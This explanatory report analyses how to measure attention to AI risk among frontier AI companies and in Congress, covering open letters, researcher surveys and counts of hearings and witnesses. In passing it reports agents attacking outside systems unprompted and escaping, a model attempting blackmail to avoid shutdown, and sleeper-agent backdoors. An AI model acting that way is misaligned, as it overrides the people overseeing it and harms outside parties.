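# Attention to AI risk in industry and in government: how the gap is measured and explained

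## What a gap in attention is, and what has to be compared

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies build some of the most capable AI systems, called for more government oversight of AI, but the federal government did not act quickly to provide it. The Associated Press article *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported "a yawning disconnect" between an industry that warns of threats to humanity's existence and a federal government that often struggles with its basic functions.

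The complaint is hard to check because both "attention" and "AI risk" can mean several things. In the broad sense, AI risk covers any harm from AI, including job loss, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), biased decisions about loans or hiring, fraud, and catastrophe. Catastrophic AI risk covers only harm on the scale of mass death, or loss of human control over AI systems. A legislature can therefore do a lot of work on AI risk in the broad sense without addressing catastrophic risk.

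A comparison also has to specify whose attention is measured. "Industry" here means mainly the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It includes both their leaders and their employees, whose views may differ. Chipmakers and firms that rent out computing power also send executives to hearings, but they are suppliers, and their views reflect a different business. University researchers and campaigners who sign the same open letters are not part of industry. In most of the available data, the legislature is the US Congress, including its 535 voting members, their committees and their staff. The British and European parliaments and the US state legislatures serve as comparisons. The executive is the US president, the departments and the regulatory agencies, and abroad it is the British government and the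 European Commission.

### Salience, concern and action

Salience is how prominent an issue is for a person or an institution compared with the other issues competing for attention, whereas concern involves no such comparison. A senator may sincerely worry about AI and still give it no hearing, speech or staff time because other matters come first. Attention is the observable evidence of salience, such as the hearings a committee holds, the bills members introduce and the statements they make. An agenda is the list of subjects that get this attention. *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes the political scientist John Kingdon, who limited the agenda to subjects to which officials "are paying some serious attention at any given time". Action, such as a law, a binding rule or a budget, is a further step that most subjects on an agenda never reach.

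People can be concerned about an issue without giving it much attention. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people gave more attention to COVID-19 they gave less to climate change, but their worry about climate change did not fall. Good Authority, a political science site, gives a similar example in which an economic crisis temporarily draws voters' attention away from immigration. On AI, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. It also cites a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Quoting only the 60% figure would overstate how salient the issue is.

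Scholars themselves have been loose with the word. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, complained that political scientists often write about salience and seldom define it, and that their usual survey question, about the "most important problem" facing the country, mixes up two things: how much an issue matters to someone, and how far things are from what that person wants. In the simplest version of his model, each issue gets a score:

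importance × size of the problem = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|

Here *b* is the weight a person gives the issue, *S* is what the person wants and *Q* is what the person is getting. The most important problem is the issue with the highest score. Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 0.2 and sees a distance of 5 between *S* and *Q*, for a score of 1.0, and gives the economy a weight of 0.3 and a distance of 2, for a score of 0.6, so AI ranks first. If prices then jump and the economic distance grows to 6, the economy scores 1.8 and AI drops to second, though the voter's view of AI has not changed. A fall in an issue's rank is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped caring about it.

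### Why a legislature's attention is scarce

Legislatures, like voters, have limited time for many competing issues. In 2025, the House of Representatives was in session for 582 hours over 169 days and the Senate for 1,265 hours over 202 days, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Members of the two chambers introduced 10,488 bills. If the House had spent all its floor time on the 6,926 bills its own members introduced, each would have had about five minutes. Sixty-nine measures became public law that year, so an AI bill that stalls is not unusual. From January to the end of August 2026, the House sat for 378 hours and the Senate for 664, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Members introduced another 5,069 bills in that period, and 34 measures became public law.

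Committees ease the competition for attention because a dozen of them can hold hearings on different subjects in the same morning, but the floor can't do this. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Lewallen, 2024) uses the term "serial shift" for the move from handling many issues at once in committee to handling one at a time when a decision is due. Issues are more likely to be displaced at that second stage, and an issue can collect hearings for years without reaching the floor.

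The other limit on congressional attention is staff. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted names in House telephone directories and found that committee staff fell 38%, from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023. Senate committee staff grew slightly, from 1,084 in 1977 to 1,194 in 2022, according to Saksa in the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call. Most of the House decline came between 1994 and 1995, so it cannot explain any change since AI became prominent, though it reduces the attention the House can give every technical subject. A House member's own office has about 15 staff, and the roughly eight in Washington have to cover every subject the member votes on. Capitol Hill staff also tend to have little experience. Co-Equal, a group that wants a better-resourced Congress, puts their median tenure in 2019 at just over three years and reports record turnover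 in 2025.

The best long-run evidence that attention to some issues displaces attention to others comes from *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005). Jones and Baumgartner sorted more than 60,000 congressional hearings since the Second World War by subject and matched them with Gallup polls on the most important problem. When the public worried more about defence and foreign affairs, Congress devoted a smaller share of its hearings to a range of domestic subjects, including health, education, energy and crime. In the 1950s and 1960s, hearings on the economy did not follow the unemployment rate, and Jones and Baumgartner suspect that the Cold War, Vietnam and unrest in American cities had crowded the economy out. They warn against reading much into a mismatch between a problem and the response to it without checking what else was on the agenda. A low number of AI hearings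 in a year of war or budget crisis is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers had dismissed the subject.

### Awareness, priority and action

"Government is not paying attention" can describe three different situations, and each calls for its own evidence.

An awareness gap exists if people in the industry know of a risk and lawmakers do not. Showing that one exists requires finding out what lawmakers know, either by interviewing or surveying members and staff or by checking whether their views change after a briefing. Lawmakers' silence about a risk doesn't show that they are unaware of it, since people know many things they don't talk about. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post on AI safety, claims that awareness is low and that the people who shape AI policy mostly do not believe the problem exists. These are separate claims, because a lawmaker may have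 heard the argument for catastrophic risk and found it unconvincing. Another briefing may not change that lawmaker's mind.

In a priority gap, both sides know of the risk but only one ranks it highly. A lawmaker may rank it low because they doubt the danger or because other dangers look closer. Questions such as "are you concerned about X?" cannot detect this gap, because people can say yes without ranking X above anything else. Better evidence comes from forced rankings and from choices in which attention to AI uses up something scarce, such as one of the few hearings a committee chair can schedule in a month.

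The action gap concerns what governments and companies do. The evidence for governments is laws, binding rules, enforcement and money. For companies, it is what they spend on safety or which products they hold back, and a chief executive's speech does not count. An action gap can exist without the other two. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) separates the question of why an issue reaches the agenda from why policies on the agenda are never adopted, and Congress has often stalled between those two stages. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) lists privacy and social media as earlier technology subjects on which Congress stalled. On any subject, it is normal for some attention not to lead to law. Jones and Baumgartner found that the public's priorities rose and fell together with hearings on ten of sixteen subjects, but with new statutes on only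 seven, and less closely. A low ratio of AI laws to AI hearings is therefore notable only if it is lower than the ratio on other subjects.

None of the three gaps shows which side has the right level of attention. The companies may be too worried, the legislators may be too relaxed, or both may be paying too little attention. Governments sometimes underreact to a danger and sometimes overreact. Jones and Baumgartner cite the invasion of Iraq, based on claims about weapons of mass destruction, as an overreaction to an ambiguous signal. A count of hearings can't settle who is right about AI, because that depends on how large the risk is and what more attention would achieve.

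### Three levels of subject

Even a careful count goes wrong if it lumps unlike things together. A hearing, a bill or a statement can concern AI at three levels:

1. AI in general, including its uses and its promotion.
2. AI harms of any kind.
3. Catastrophic AI risk.

The levels are nested, so anything that counts at level 3 also counts at levels 2 and 1. For example, a hypothetical legislature might hold 200 hearings in a year.

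| Level | Subject | Hearings | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in general | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | AI harms of any kind | 8 | 4% |
| 3 | Catastrophic AI risk | 1 | 0.5% |

One observer can accurately report that a tenth of the hearings dealt with AI, and another that only one dealt with catastrophe. If the next year brings twenty more hearings on AI in schools and power for data centres, and nothing else changes, attention doubles at level 1 and stays the same at level 3. The result also depends on whether hearings or statements are counted. If a senator raises human extinction during a hearing on chip exports, only the statement counts at level 3.

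Real records show this pattern. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) covers US federal measures that include a bill section naming AI as a possible subject for flood-forecasting research and an act setting up AI training for government purchasing staff. Both are about AI, but neither addresses the risk of losing control of it. At the state level, *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by states' AI committees with research papers on AI risk from human-computer interaction and neighbouring fields. Misinformation came up about equally often, in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the papers. AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones came up in 48% of the papers and in none of the reports. *Regulating AI* calls such frequencies a rough proxy for attention, and the papers came from a catalogue of AI risks, which makes them more likely to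 mention such risks, but that can't account for a contrast of 48% with zero. The states therefore look like the researchers on a count at level 2 but very different from them on a count close to level 3.

Level 1 can also rise for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects that once AI becomes a major political issue, popular opposition to it will focus on whatever already dominates politics, such as economic anxiety. Leicht also expects that people may understand that AI carries risks but misunderstand which ones. Separating attention to AI from concern about catastrophe is also useful when studying individuals. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to score each member of Congress separately on how seriously they take AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive work), on concern about existential risk, and on competition with China.

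### Rules for a fair comparison

The evidence on industry and government has to come from the same period, because the industry's position on regulation has changed. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported that technology executives loosely endorsed regulation at a closed Senate meeting in September 2023. In May 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing firm CoreWeave pressed senators for minimal regulation, according to Axios (2025). By September 2026, the heads of three AI companies wanted more oversight. The gap looks very large if their 2026 appeal is compared with what Congress did in 2025, but very small if the May 2025 testimony is used instead. Even when the periods match, a view on regulation is only an indirect indicator of attention to risk, since an executive can think a danger is serious and still expect a law to make things worse.

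Both sides also have to be talking about the same risk. A company's warnings about extinction should be compared with what lawmakers say about catastrophic risk, and its worries about deepfakes with what they say about deepfakes. The wording should match as far as possible, though the respondents may still differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) brings together two surveys that asked, in identical terms, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed; in 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The researchers caution that the populations, dates and settings differed, so the difference of about 30 points cannot be attributed to any one of these.

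Every count needs a denominator, the total it is divided by. The one hearing at level 3 in the invented legislature is 0.5% of all hearings, 5% of hearings on AI and 12.5% of hearings on AI harms, and picking whichever percentage suits an argument is not measurement. The choice matters most when the two sides have different totals. Jones and Baumgartner found that in 1981, 68% of the American public named the economy as the country's most important problem, while Congress gave it about 7% of its hearings. The poll pushed people towards a single answer, whereas committees spread their hearings over every subject, so the difference between these figures is not in itself evidence of neglect. The 7% was also the largest share the economy received in any year of the postwar series, which means Congress was giving it exceptional attention compared with its own past. An AI share of 2% or 3% likewise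 needs to be compared with earlier years and with other subjects before it is called small.

Finally, the comparison should be between people in similar positions. A chief executive should be compared with a party leader, a committee chair or the president, and an engineer at an AI company with an ordinary member of Congress or a staffer. Comparing three outspoken chief executives with the average of all 535 members of Congress exaggerates the gap, because people who volunteer for a public appeal are among the most worried in their industry, while the average includes members who have never dealt with the subject. Even then, an imbalance remains, because AI is the whole business of an AI company but only one of dozens of subjects for a legislator. The same is true of banking for bankers and the committees that oversee them. Some gap in attention is therefore to be expected in any industry,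 and the useful comparison is with the gap in other industries whose products can do great harm.

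## How prominent AI risk is inside the industry, and why

Most claims that the AI industry takes catastrophic risk seriously rest on public statements that some of its members have signed since 2023. But a person can sign such a statement without ranking AI above any other worry. When a large survey asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most, few named catastrophe.

### Public statements, 2023 to 2026

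The best-known early example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not commit to any policy. MeriTalk, a news site, counted more than 350 signers on the first day, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

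In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, made a much stronger demand. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on 22 October. The Future of Life Institute claimed more than 15,000 the same day, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000. The most noticed signers were Nobel laureates, religious leaders, politicians and celebrities, including Prince Harry. The total is only weak evidence of worry inside the industry, though it is good evidence of worry elsewhere.

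The main document from staff is the letter "Pacing the Frontier" of 28 July 2026, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It concerns automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signers saw "a real risk" that this would speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing such development. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company.

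On its first day the letter had 1,134 signers, all at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 533 signers were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other companies. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and 267 people signed anonymously.

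The company heads went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk publicly agreed within hours. Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

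In November, Amodei (2026) turned the appeal into an outline for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay is therefore not evidence that industry leaders want a pause, and neither is the employee letter.

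### What a signature is worth as evidence

People sign an open letter if they hear about it, agree with it and think signing is worth the trouble, so the signers are not a random sample of staff. Their number also grows as word spreads. The count for "Pacing the Frontier" had risen to more than 1,200 the day after its release, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. Working out what share of staff signed would also require each company's headcount. Anthropic's employees made up 47% of the first day's list and Google's 17%, although Google is by far the larger employer, so the letter is much stronger evidence about Anthropic's staff than about Google's.

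The signers include chief scientists and heads of safety teams, and also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. The last three belong to the industry, but their signatures add little to what is known about the views of the people who train the models.

The Decoder pointed out that the signers disagree among themselves and that they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. Seventy left comments in akrolsmir's copy of the list. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous but wants the option to slow down if it becomes so. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed so that any attempt would at least be carefully planned. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation, and her list of risks includes labour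 markets and the environment. Of these four comments, only Gao's is clear evidence that the signer ranks catastrophe high among their concerns.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a firm supporter of the letter says they missed it because they were on vacation. Other employees may have kept quiet to protect their jobs, or may never have seen the letter.

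More Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter about military use of AI than signed "Pacing the Frontier", which is about runaway AI research. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand signers, all from those two companies, for an appeal to resist the US military's pressure for looser limits on the use of AI. The first day's list for "Pacing the Frontier" had only 521 people from the two companies, and the figure would be 711 even if every signature added by 2 August came from them. The comparison is rough, because the organisers may have reached different numbers of people and a dispute with the Pentagon was in the news. But it suggests that catastrophe is not the only risk that concerns people in frontier companies.

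Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of concern about risk than signatures. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, whether or not competitors did the same. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he disclosed the delay in November. According to Berkowitz, OpenAI had announced in August that it would slow development of its model Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. Berkowitz also noted that Anthropic has gone back and forth on whether slowing down unilaterally is worthwhile. These actions show that leaders at both companies sometimes put reducing risk ahead of speed, though OpenAI's concern about cyberattacks may not have been a concern about catastrophe.

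### Surveys of the wider field

The results differ for a wider group of technologists. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what the team believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team, at University College London (UCL), collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to a preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and produced 4,260 usable responses from 92 countries. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. The usable responses come to 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 23% in companies or the public sector.

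Respondents answered one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the category for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, came to 3.4%, or about 126 people. Alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control, came to 4.0%.

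The often-quoted 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Someone afraid of losing control of a future AI system might have been counted under existential risk, alignment and control, "advanced AI" (2.0%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together these total at most 10.4%, and less if some answers fell under two of them. The maximum is about three times the quoted figure, but no more than malicious use alone. Malicious use probably also includes some fears of mass death, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped it. The team also takes a position in the debate, presenting the result as a corrective to a focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

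The question is still a good measure of salience because it makes people choose, but it doesn't record their second choice. A researcher who thinks extinction is quite possible might still name misinformation, which is already happening. An earlier survey, in 2023, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how unsure they are. For this report, the problem is that the answers can't be compared with the 3.4%, because they measure how likely researchers think these outcomes are rather than how much they prioritize them.

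According to Karanam, the 3% share was the same for researchers in companies and in universities. Those in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more of them named hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). "Industry" here includes anyone at any company who had posted an AI paper, and the published results do not report frontier developers separately, so they can't show how staff at Anthropic or OpenAI would have answered.

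Pew Research Center surveyed both AI experts and US adults for *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025). It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned, and how concerned they were about particular harms. O'Donovan and colleagues put the number of experts at 1,013.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
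| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 38% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| … about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| … about bias | 55% | 55% |
| … about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

The experts were less worried than the public overall. A shortage of women among the experts does not explain the difference, even though women worried more than men in both groups, because 24% of the women experts were more concerned than excited, against 55% of women in the public. The experts were as worried as the public about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. The groups differed most on jobs, human connection and their own prospects, with 76% of experts expecting AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

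These are harms of ordinary use, and someone can be optimistic about AI in daily life and still fear a catastrophe. Pew's figures therefore do not show that experts think extinction is less likely than the public does. They do contradict the common assumption that people who understand AI are more worried about all its risks.

On this evidence, catastrophic risk is salient to the leaders of the main frontier developers and to some of their staff, most visibly at Anthropic. In 2024 it was not the leading worry of AI researchers at large, in companies or universities. Both surveys predate the advances and incidents of 2026, so researchers' views may since have moved closer to those of the frontier developers. Testing this would require putting the UCL team's question to a random sample of staff at those developers and, in the same month, to a new sample of researchers elsewhere. Until then,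 the evidence supports saying that AI company leaders warn of catastrophe, but a claim that "AI experts" do so needs to specify which experts and how many.

### Why the risk is prominent at frontier developers

Staff at frontier labs see new capabilities early and every day, and several signers of the employee letter gave this as their reason for signing. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years at Google testing what AI systems can do, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the events before the letter. In April Anthropic disclosed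 that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a mechanism that would make a global pause possible. On 21 July, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped.

The timing fits this explanation well, since Amodei asked for stronger action as the systems became more capable, while his general beliefs stayed the same. In January 2026, he set out the risks at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) but also warned against "doomerism" and against extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. By September he wanted a slowdown, though he maintained that demanding one in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra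 time.

However, daily contact with AI does not explain who worries. Three-quarters of the UCL respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, yet very few of them named existential risk. Their employers may not have had the newest models, but Google and Meta do train frontier systems, and their staff supplied far fewer of the letter's signatures than Anthropic's staff did.

Another possible reason is reputation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how the company benefits from being known for caution. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He describes a similar effect, at times, among customers and in the media. Critics such as the investor Chamath Palihapitiya go further and read his September essay as a bid for market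 power, though that charge concerns lobbying more than salience. Reputation can explain why and when a worried executive speaks in public. The September calls came amid what Berkowitz described as "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage", when silence would have looked bad. But reputation is a poor explanation for a worry that executives stated years earlier.

Legal liability gives companies reason both to voice concern about AI risk and to keep quiet about it. A company whose agents break into other firms' systems has reason to look careful, but an executive who predicts disaster gives future plaintiffs proof that the company foresaw it. US public companies must list the main risks to their business in their annual reports, but counting the reports that mention AI risk would exaggerate attention to it. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, because a warning helps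 the company if shareholders later sue, and they carry the same paragraphs over from year to year. Many of these passages concern harm to the company, such as a copyright suit or a rival's better product. A count of reports up to September 2026 would also leave out Anthropic, which was still preparing to sell shares to the public then, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.

Social networks among employees probably help make AI risk prominent inside the industry, but there is little evidence for this. Frontier developers hire from one another, and colleagues passed the employee letter to each other before it came out. Some signers wanted people to influence one another in this way. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies see that the others also want to slow down. Signers' comments repeatedly mention races, competitive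 pressure and the need to prepare before a crisis. They could have picked up these themes from years of shared conversation, or from the letter they had just read, which also mentions competitive pressure. A researcher would need to know what people believed before they joined a company and whom they talked to afterwards to distinguish between these explanations.

The founders' own beliefs explain more. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he, Altman and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement in 2023, when AI was far weaker, so their concern cannot have originated with events in 2026. The UCL survey suggests that expecting powerful AI is linked to worrying about it. Among researchers who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The first group was also much more likely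 to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who expect very powerful AI have more reason both to fear it and to build it, and someone who starts a company to build such systems almost certainly expects them to work.

Founders then attract people who think as they do. If employees self-select in this way, worry should cluster at the company best known for caution. Anthropic accounts for nearly half the signatures, which fits self-selection better than an explanation based on capabilities alone. Worry can also keep people away from these companies. An Anthropic employee resigned over safety days before Amodei's September essay, and some of the most worried people never join a frontier developer. The size of the self-selection effect is unknown, since employees may also have grown more worried after they joined. It still matters when comparing industry with government. Candidates for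 Congress don't need a view on superintelligence to win a seat, so a frontier developer's staff and a legislature would differ in how much they thought about catastrophic risk even if both had the same information.

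## Counting hearings and witnesses

Hearings are the easiest sign of congressional attention to count, because committees publish the dates, titles and witnesses. But the totals depend on how the researcher decides which hearings to include, and it is hard to tell from a title whether anyone discussed catastrophic risks.

### How a hearing count is made

Researchers usually get hearing titles, dates and committees from Congress.gov, and transcripts from govinfo, the US Government Publishing Office's website. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) used govinfo to build *CoCoHD*, a dataset of 32,697 hearings held between January 1997 and January 2024. This was difficult because committees don't have to publish transcripts, transcripts can take months or years to appear, and the same committee goes by different names in different records. The researchers could get no transcripts from 2021 and 2022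 for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, because video had taken priority over text during the pandemic.

A search of transcripts will understate recent attention because transcripts can appear months after a hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 10 September 2025, but the transcript, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), has a processing date of 9 February 2026. Anyone who counted from transcripts at the end of 2025 would have missed that hearing.

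Anyone counting hearings must also choose which terms to search for and where to search for them. A search of titles for "artificial intelligence" would also miss that hearing, because its title has only the abbreviation. A wider search brings in hearings that have nothing to do with AI. The tracker *Hearings* searches for AI in either the title or the committee's name. In May 2026 it listed a House hearing on "court packing" (adding seats to the Supreme Court to change its majority) because the subcommittee holding it also covers AI.

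A full-text search finds remarks about AI at hearings on other subjects, but it also picks up every passing mention in transcripts that average more than 33,000 words, so someone has to read the matches before the count means much. When Hiray and colleagues read 1,000 of the sentences that contained at least one of about 100 energy-related words, they judged 291 irrelevant, some because the speaker had merely named a committee.

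The dataset also provides a rough denominator of about 1,200 hearings a year (32,697 over 27 years). A total is hard to use without a denominator, search terms and dates. For example, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate Group's Roadmap Is Call to Action on AI Innovation* (2024) attributes a Senate policy document to "more than 50 hearings". That may be right, but we can't compare it with another count without knowing what qualified as a hearing on AI.

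### The AI Index witness series

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts witness appearances instead of hearings, so a person who testified three times counts three times. The researchers searched hearing titles and descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm" and "automation", then checked by hand that AI was the hearing's central subject. They found 425 appearances at 107 hearings since January 2017. The appendix gives the data's end date as 30 January 2025, which is probably a mistake for 2026, since the series has 102 appearances in 2025.

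| Starting year | Appearances that year | Change by 2025 (102 appearances) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | about 20 times as many |
| 2022 | 18 | nearly 6 times as many |
| 2023 | 131 | 22% fewer |

Stanford HAI lists the twentyfold rise among its chapter highlights. The figure is correct, but its 2017 baseline is only five witnesses, who probably appeared at one or two hearings. One more panel of four that year would have cut the growth to about elevenfold. The comparison with 2022 is more reliable and shows how sharply Congress reacted after ChatGPT came out late that year. 2023 is the most useful baseline for judging whether lawmakers have kept pace with the industry's growing alarm, and the number of witnesses fell after that year while AI systems became much more capable. The series ends before the incidents and appeals of 2026, so it doesn't cover Congress's response to them.

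The number of witnesses can also double without any more hearings on AI if a chair invites six people instead of three. Across the whole series, there were about four witnesses per hearing. At that rate, Congress held roughly 33 AI hearings in 2023 and 26 in 2025, or 2.7% and 2.1% of the 1,200 hearings it holds in a typical year. In 2017 the share was about 0.1%.

Hiray and colleagues cite a count of 156 hearings on climate, energy and the environment in 2023, nearly five times the estimate for AI. But that count covers three long-established subjects with their own committees, and it used different rules from the AI count. Even the economy never accounted for more than about 7% of hearings in Jones and Baumgartner's postwar series. By that standard, Congress gave AI a fair amount of time for a subject it had barely touched six years earlier.

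The mix of witnesses also changed. Companies supplied 13% of them in the Congress of 2017–18 and 37% in 2025. Over the same period, the share from government fell from 35% to 10%, and the share from universities fell from 26% to 15%. The largest category in 2025 was "other", a catch-all that includes civil society and non-profit organisations. It made up 38% of the 102 appearances, about one appearance more than industry. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, but that is true only if "other" is excluded, and it doesn't show that industry dominates the hearings. The shares also don't distinguish frontier developers from other companies, so they can't show how often Congress heard from the firms whose leaders warn of catastrophe.

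General AI governance drew the most witnesses of any subject (113), followed by national security and defence (74). The House was more active than the Senate on most subjects, and on finance and economic policy it heard 36 witnesses to the Senate's three. There is no category for catastrophic risk, so a session on losing control of AI would probably go under governance or national security, alongside sessions on other topics. The series therefore measures attention at level 1, AI in general, and could have risen or fallen without any change at level 3.

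### One hearing, member by member

Finding level 3 requires reading what members said. *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, a hearing held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025, is a useful test. The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by declaring a "new Cold War" with AI at its centre. A researcher going by the title would file the hearing under national security and read no further.

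Sixteen members attended and 14 asked questions. The table puts each of the 14 at the highest level they reached, counting only their own words and not the witnesses'.

| Highest level reached | Members | What they raised |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Catastrophic risk | Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda, Moran | AI breaking free of human control, resisting shutdown or doing its own research in ways people can't control |
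| 2. AI harms of any kind | Moolenaar, Carson, Moulton, Johnson, Brown, Nunn, Khanna | Censorship, deepfakes, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, job losses |
| 1. AI in general | LaHood, Torres, Hinson | State regulation, energy supply, export controls, Chinese copying |

Four of the 14 members, two from each party, reached level 3. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, did so before any witness spoke, by playing a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army". Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being turned off. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told him not to worry, because companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for months and then another. Clark said that developers can build such a "sleeper agent" into a system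 and that it is very hard to find. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research and development, and agreed with a witness that this was a "critical red line". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the whole world could have to deal with an independent AI if any country lost control.

Another reader might count differently. Dunn described a danger to his own banking data, which is not a catastrophic risk, and leaving him out would lower the number to three. Seth Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries do with AI "at the extremes", and counting that as level 3 would raise the number to five. Depending on these choices, between 21% and 36% of the members who spoke raised catastrophic risk at a hearing about China.

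A keyword search for "superintelligence" would have done worse. Only Ritchie Torres and Tokuda used the word, so the search would have missed Krishnamoorthi, Dunn and Moran. Torres was also describing the advantage of building it first, which he said would probably make a country the century's superpower.

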